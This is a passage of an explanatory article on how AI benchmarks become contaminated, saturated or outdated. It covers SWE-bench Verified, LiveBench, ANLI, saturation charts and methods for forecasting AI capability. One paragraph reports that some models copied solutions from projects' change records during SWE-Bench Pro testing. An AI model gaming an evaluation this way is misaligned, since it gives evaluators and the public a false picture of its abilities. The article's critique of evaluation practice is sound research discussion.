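Renewing a test by date avoids Bowman's objection, because nobody chooses questions based on which ones a particular model got wrong. LiveBench is a little closer to Dynabench, since White and colleagues decide which tasks to update partly by how well current models do on them, but they do not select individual questions based on one model's errors. However, questions chosen by date are not necessarily harder than older ones. Once models can solve a typical contest, next week's contest will not show which model is better either. A new problem may also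 closely resemble an old one in the training data.

### SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, and advised other developers to do the same. The benchmark consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report or request, along with the code as it stood before developers addressed it, and passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. The reports, requests and developers' solutions are all on the web.

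To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix for some tasks. In one case, Gemini received only the task's ID number and returned details of the report and the exact code change.

Unfair tests made this knowledge more useful. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the report never mentioned. A model can supply the name if it has memorized the original repair, but otherwise it has to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which software version had introduced a setting that the tests required but the report did not specify.

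The flawed problems number 82, or about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved fairly, a model with no prior knowledge of the problems could score at most about 84%. This ceiling is rough, because a model can sometimes guess what a flawed test requires, and the problems outside the review may have flaws too. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left to measure real progress. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score, so we know that the benchmark had become unreliable but not by how much.

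OpenAI called for new tasks that experts write privately, and did not mention Dynabench. In the meantime it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI with fewer signs of contamination. Less than five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

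The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. These answers leaked during the test, so even a recent question offers no protection if the files given to the model contain its answer. Before testing a model on SWE-bench Verified, the research group Epoch AI deletes the records of all changes made after the bug report.

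### The price of renewal

Renewing a test makes it harder to follow progress over time, and even a change in the testing software can do the same. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the same questions rose significantly, so the default chart now leaves out the older results, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

White and colleagues report that LiveBench's rankings barely changed across its first two updates, with a correlation above 0.997 each time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because most of the test stayed the same. The first update only added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. A full replacement could change the rankings more. Running every old model on the new questions, as Dynaboard was designed to do, would solve the problem, but the cost grows with each model. White and colleagues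 keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models on their leaderboard.

Renewing a test by date also leaves the newest models with the fewest problems, because few are more recent than their training data. To compare other models fairly with DeepSeek's, Jain and colleagues had to drop all problems from before September 2023, which left 349 of the 511. They estimate that the smaller number of problems alone can move scores by 1 to 1.5%.

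Hidden tests avoid some of these problems because the same questions can stay in use for longer, but outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI found the flaws in both coding benchmarks by reading the tasks and their tests, which only the organisers could have done with a fully private set. Secrecy also gives only limited protection. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that developers who may submit repeatedly can tune a model to a private test without seeing its questions, and Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets saturate much as public ones do.

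The people who run a hidden test may also have a stake in the results. Abacus.AI sponsors LiveBench and employs several of its authors, and its own Dracarys models appear on the leaderboard. There is no sign that these models had an unfair advantage, and one ranked only 14th, but other developers cannot check for one while the newest questions are private. Publishing the questions after a month allows anyone to check the answers and rerun the models, but it also exposes those questions to the next round of training.

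## The saturation chart, benchmark lifetimes and forecasts of AI capability

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues illustrated their case with a chart of well-known benchmarks, each drawn as a line rising towards the human baseline. The lines for newer benchmarks tended to be steeper, which the researchers took as a sign that the tests were becoming less useful. Others soon began using the chart to show how fast AI was improving.

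### How to read the chart

Benchmarks use different scales, so the chart converts every score. Kiela, Tristan Thrush, Kawin Ethayarajh and Amanpreet Singh explained the formula in *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update on the blog of Contextual AI:

position = (score − human score) / |first baseline − human score|

The first baseline is the best model score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The chart places this baseline at −1 and human performance at 0. Suppose the first baseline is 60 and humans score 90. A model that scores 84 is then at (84 − 90)/(90 − 60), or −0.2. If the first baseline had been 80, the same model would be at (84 − 90)/(90 − 80), or −0.6.

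| | First baseline of 60 | First baseline of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Model scoring 84 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| People, scoring 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect score of 100 | +0.33 | +1 |
| Rise on the chart for a 3-point gain | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The same three-point gain looks three times as steep on the second benchmark. A line's slope therefore depends on both how close the first model came to human performance and how fast later models improved. A benchmark released when models are already strong may have a steep line even if scores rise no faster than before.

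The date on which a line crosses zero is safer to read because it doesn't depend on the first baseline, though it does depend on the human score. If the people tested had been more careful and scored 95, the line would have crossed zero later.

Researchers usually trained the older models on examples from each benchmark, but by 2023 they often gave language models only a few examples or none. Contextual AI notes that this change makes the newer lines on the chart slightly less steep.

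### From a complaint about tests to a measure of progress

According to Contextual AI's 2023 update, scientists and publications, including *Science* in 2022, had come to use the chart as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating. Kiela and his three coauthors did not object to this use. They called the old chart "hopelessly outdated" and added newer language benchmarks, under a title about plotting progress. Yet the same post opens by complaining that "our ability to gauge these abilities has never been worse" and puts much of the blame on static benchmarks, so it uses the chart both to show progress and to criticize those benchmarks.

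*TIME* used the updated data in its 2023 article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks written for governments, also drew on the chart to describe how quickly capabilities had grown.

Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024) multiplies the scale by 100, so the first baseline is at −100. It also replaces the names of the 12 benchmarks with names of abilities. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a scenario, becomes "predictive reasoning", and GLUE becomes "language understanding". The page credits Kiela's work, but a reader who sees only the labels would think the lines measure abilities. As of early December 2026, the data still ended in 2023.

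The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to this kind of reading in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), whose title quotes a headline in *Nature*. The target was a similar graph from Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, rather than Kiela's chart. Mitchell argued that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is different from beating them at the ability, and gave four reasons:

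1. The training data may contain the test questions.
2. It may contain similar questions, so the model can reuse familiar patterns without reasoning more generally.
3. The model may rely on shortcuts. One system for spotting skin cancer had learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant tumours.
4. A high score may not predict performance in the real world as it does for a person.

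To support the third reason, Mitchell also cites keywords that gave away the answers in a natural language inference benchmark, the same kind of artifact that Kiela and colleagues used in their argument. The objection therefore supports the chart's original purpose. It is also compatible with real progress, which Mitchell calls "astounding".

A line can reach zero quickly because models improved quickly or because the test was easy to beat, and the chart doesn't show which. Around 2019, models were passing the human baseline on GLUE while scoring below 51% on the later rounds of ANLI. A chart of GLUE alone would make the same models look much more capable than a chart of ANLI alone.

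### Measuring when a benchmark stops working

The human baseline is also a poor guide to saturation. In a study that appeared at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top models are tied and near the highest level observed. They use the term stagnation when the top models are tied but could still improve. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case of stagnation that ended when a new kind of model arrived.

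The study cites Kiela's *Dynabench*, and Zeerak Talat co-wrote both papers. Its saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the spread between the top five models divided by the expected noise. The index is close to 1 when the spread is small compared with the noise and close to 0 when the spread is relatively large.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as high saturation. This count depends heavily on the noise estimate. Test sizes range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to keep the largest tests from dominating. This treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22. The last column below shows their five worked examples recalculated with the actual number of questions.

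| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Published index | Index with the actual number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | Below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | Below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | Below 0.01 |

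The larger noise allowance is defensible because leaderboards also contain errors from differences in prompts and testing software, but whether LiveCodeBench counts as saturated depends on this allowance. When the study checked its results using the actual test size, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, though their order changed little, with a correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

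LiveBench has the highest index of the five despite its regular updates. Its top models were tied at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation.

Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests saturate much as public ones do, but they had only eight private benchmarks, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from keeping tests private. They count just four in another version of the paper, so the classification is also uncertain. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age, which matters for Dynabench because it relied largely on crowd workers. However, the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the study could not fully separate the effect of age from that of who wrote the questions.

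Of the benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The increase with age was not statistically significant, but age and test size were the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined all the factors. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index allows for less noise in them.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates and adversarial data collection, and name Dynabench as a design that resists saturation. They base this on a qualitative argument about moving targets. Their 60 benchmarks include ANLI but not Dynabench as a whole, and ANLI is not one of the five they examine in detail.

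### Did ANLI last longer?

ANLI's later scores are a more direct test of the 2021 hope that adversarial benchmarks would last longer. Nie and colleagues presented their method as an alternative to "a static benchmark that will quickly saturate". The later results below date from about 2023 and come from HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Anli Test*, a leaderboard that collects published scores.

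| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2019 | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| PaLM 2-L, given one example | 73.1% | 63.4% | 67.1% |
| T5-3B, prompted with explanations | 81.8% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

After about four years, the best of these models still missed a quarter of ANLI's round 3 questions, whereas models had matched people on GLUE within about a year. Contextual AI wrote in 2023 that Dynabench's adversarial datasets remained "far from solved", which was a fair description. An ANLI example cost about twice as much as an SNLI one, and on this evidence the extra money probably did make the benchmark last longer.

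It is less clear how much of that came from better questions. Scores started low and had further to climb because of how workers collected the questions. Some of the remaining errors may also reflect disputed labels, which better models would not fix. Developers of large language models have mostly lost interest in natural language inference, so a benchmark may remain unsaturated partly because few people are still trying to improve scores on it. The 2023 scores cannot show whether current models can answer the remaining questions.

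The rounds' order of difficulty also changed. Workers wrote round 3 against a stronger model than round 2, and RoBERTa scored lower on it, but both later models scored higher on round 3 than on round 2. The questions that fooled the strongest model that workers wrote against in 2019 were therefore not the hardest for its successors, a risk that Kiela and colleagues had admitted.

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the puzzles that stagnated, lasted a much shorter time. It consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when it launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head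 Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup.

The score in the adapted setup rose from almost zero to perfect in about eight months, while the standard setup still separated the two models by nearly nine points. Whether ARC-AGI-3 had reached the end of its lifetime by November depends on the setup and the definition of saturation.

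### Forecasting beyond the human baseline

Kiela's chart can help date past milestones but is a poor basis for long-range forecasts. If models start at a baseline of 60% on a benchmark where humans score 90%, and gain 10 percentage points a year, they match people after three years and reach 100% after four. Extending the line for another year gives an impossible score of 110%. Progress on the chart has to stop at +0.33, which represents a perfect score, even if the models keep improving.

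METR, a research group that tests AI systems, avoids this ceiling by measuring the length of the tasks that models can complete, since a task can always be longer. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. They then estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. In early 2025 the best model's horizon was around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings would bring it to nearly seven hours.

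Kwa and colleagues also criticise benchmarks whose makers choose tasks that are difficult for current models, because this biases the comparison between models and people. Bowman raises a similar concern about the ranking of models.

Estimating time horizons still requires suitable tasks. Once a model can complete almost every task in the collection, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the longest ones. Adding more long tasks means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each, so METR's task collection is also expensive to renew.

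A different solution is to combine many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does. The method gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. A model is expected to score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the difficulty.

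| Model | Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| B | 3 | 95% | 50% |
| C | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

On the easy benchmark, progress seems almost to stop after B, but on the joined scale the step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B. The method can place the hard benchmark relative to the easy one only if some models have been tested on both. It also assumes a curve, and the two steps are equal because of that assumption. If the makers of the hard benchmark had selected questions that B got wrong, B's score would be too low, which would distort the estimates of both B's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

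Epoch AI maintains a public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and has tried to use the approach to detect sudden accelerations in progress. It acknowledges that its test covered a simple case with a single turning point, and that a real acceleration may be gradual.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes a way to get more information from old tests. It cites *Dynabench* and the study by Akhtar and colleagues, and argues that benchmarks can't be continually updated fast enough to keep pace with models because new tasks take too much time and money. Two models may reach the same correct answer in different ways, so the researchers gave a language model pairs of transcripts, all with correct answers, and asked it to judge which showed more capability. They used these judgements to predict how well 16 newer models would do on harder questions.

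The predictions had about one-fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. But the baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model would be as capable as the average model of the previous half-year, which is bound to be too low when models are improving. A forecast that continued the recent trend would have been a tougher comparison.

The method was also less reliable in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-year periods tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which work through a problem at length before answering. Predictions from METR's trend and Epoch AI's scale carry a similar risk because they are also based on past models.
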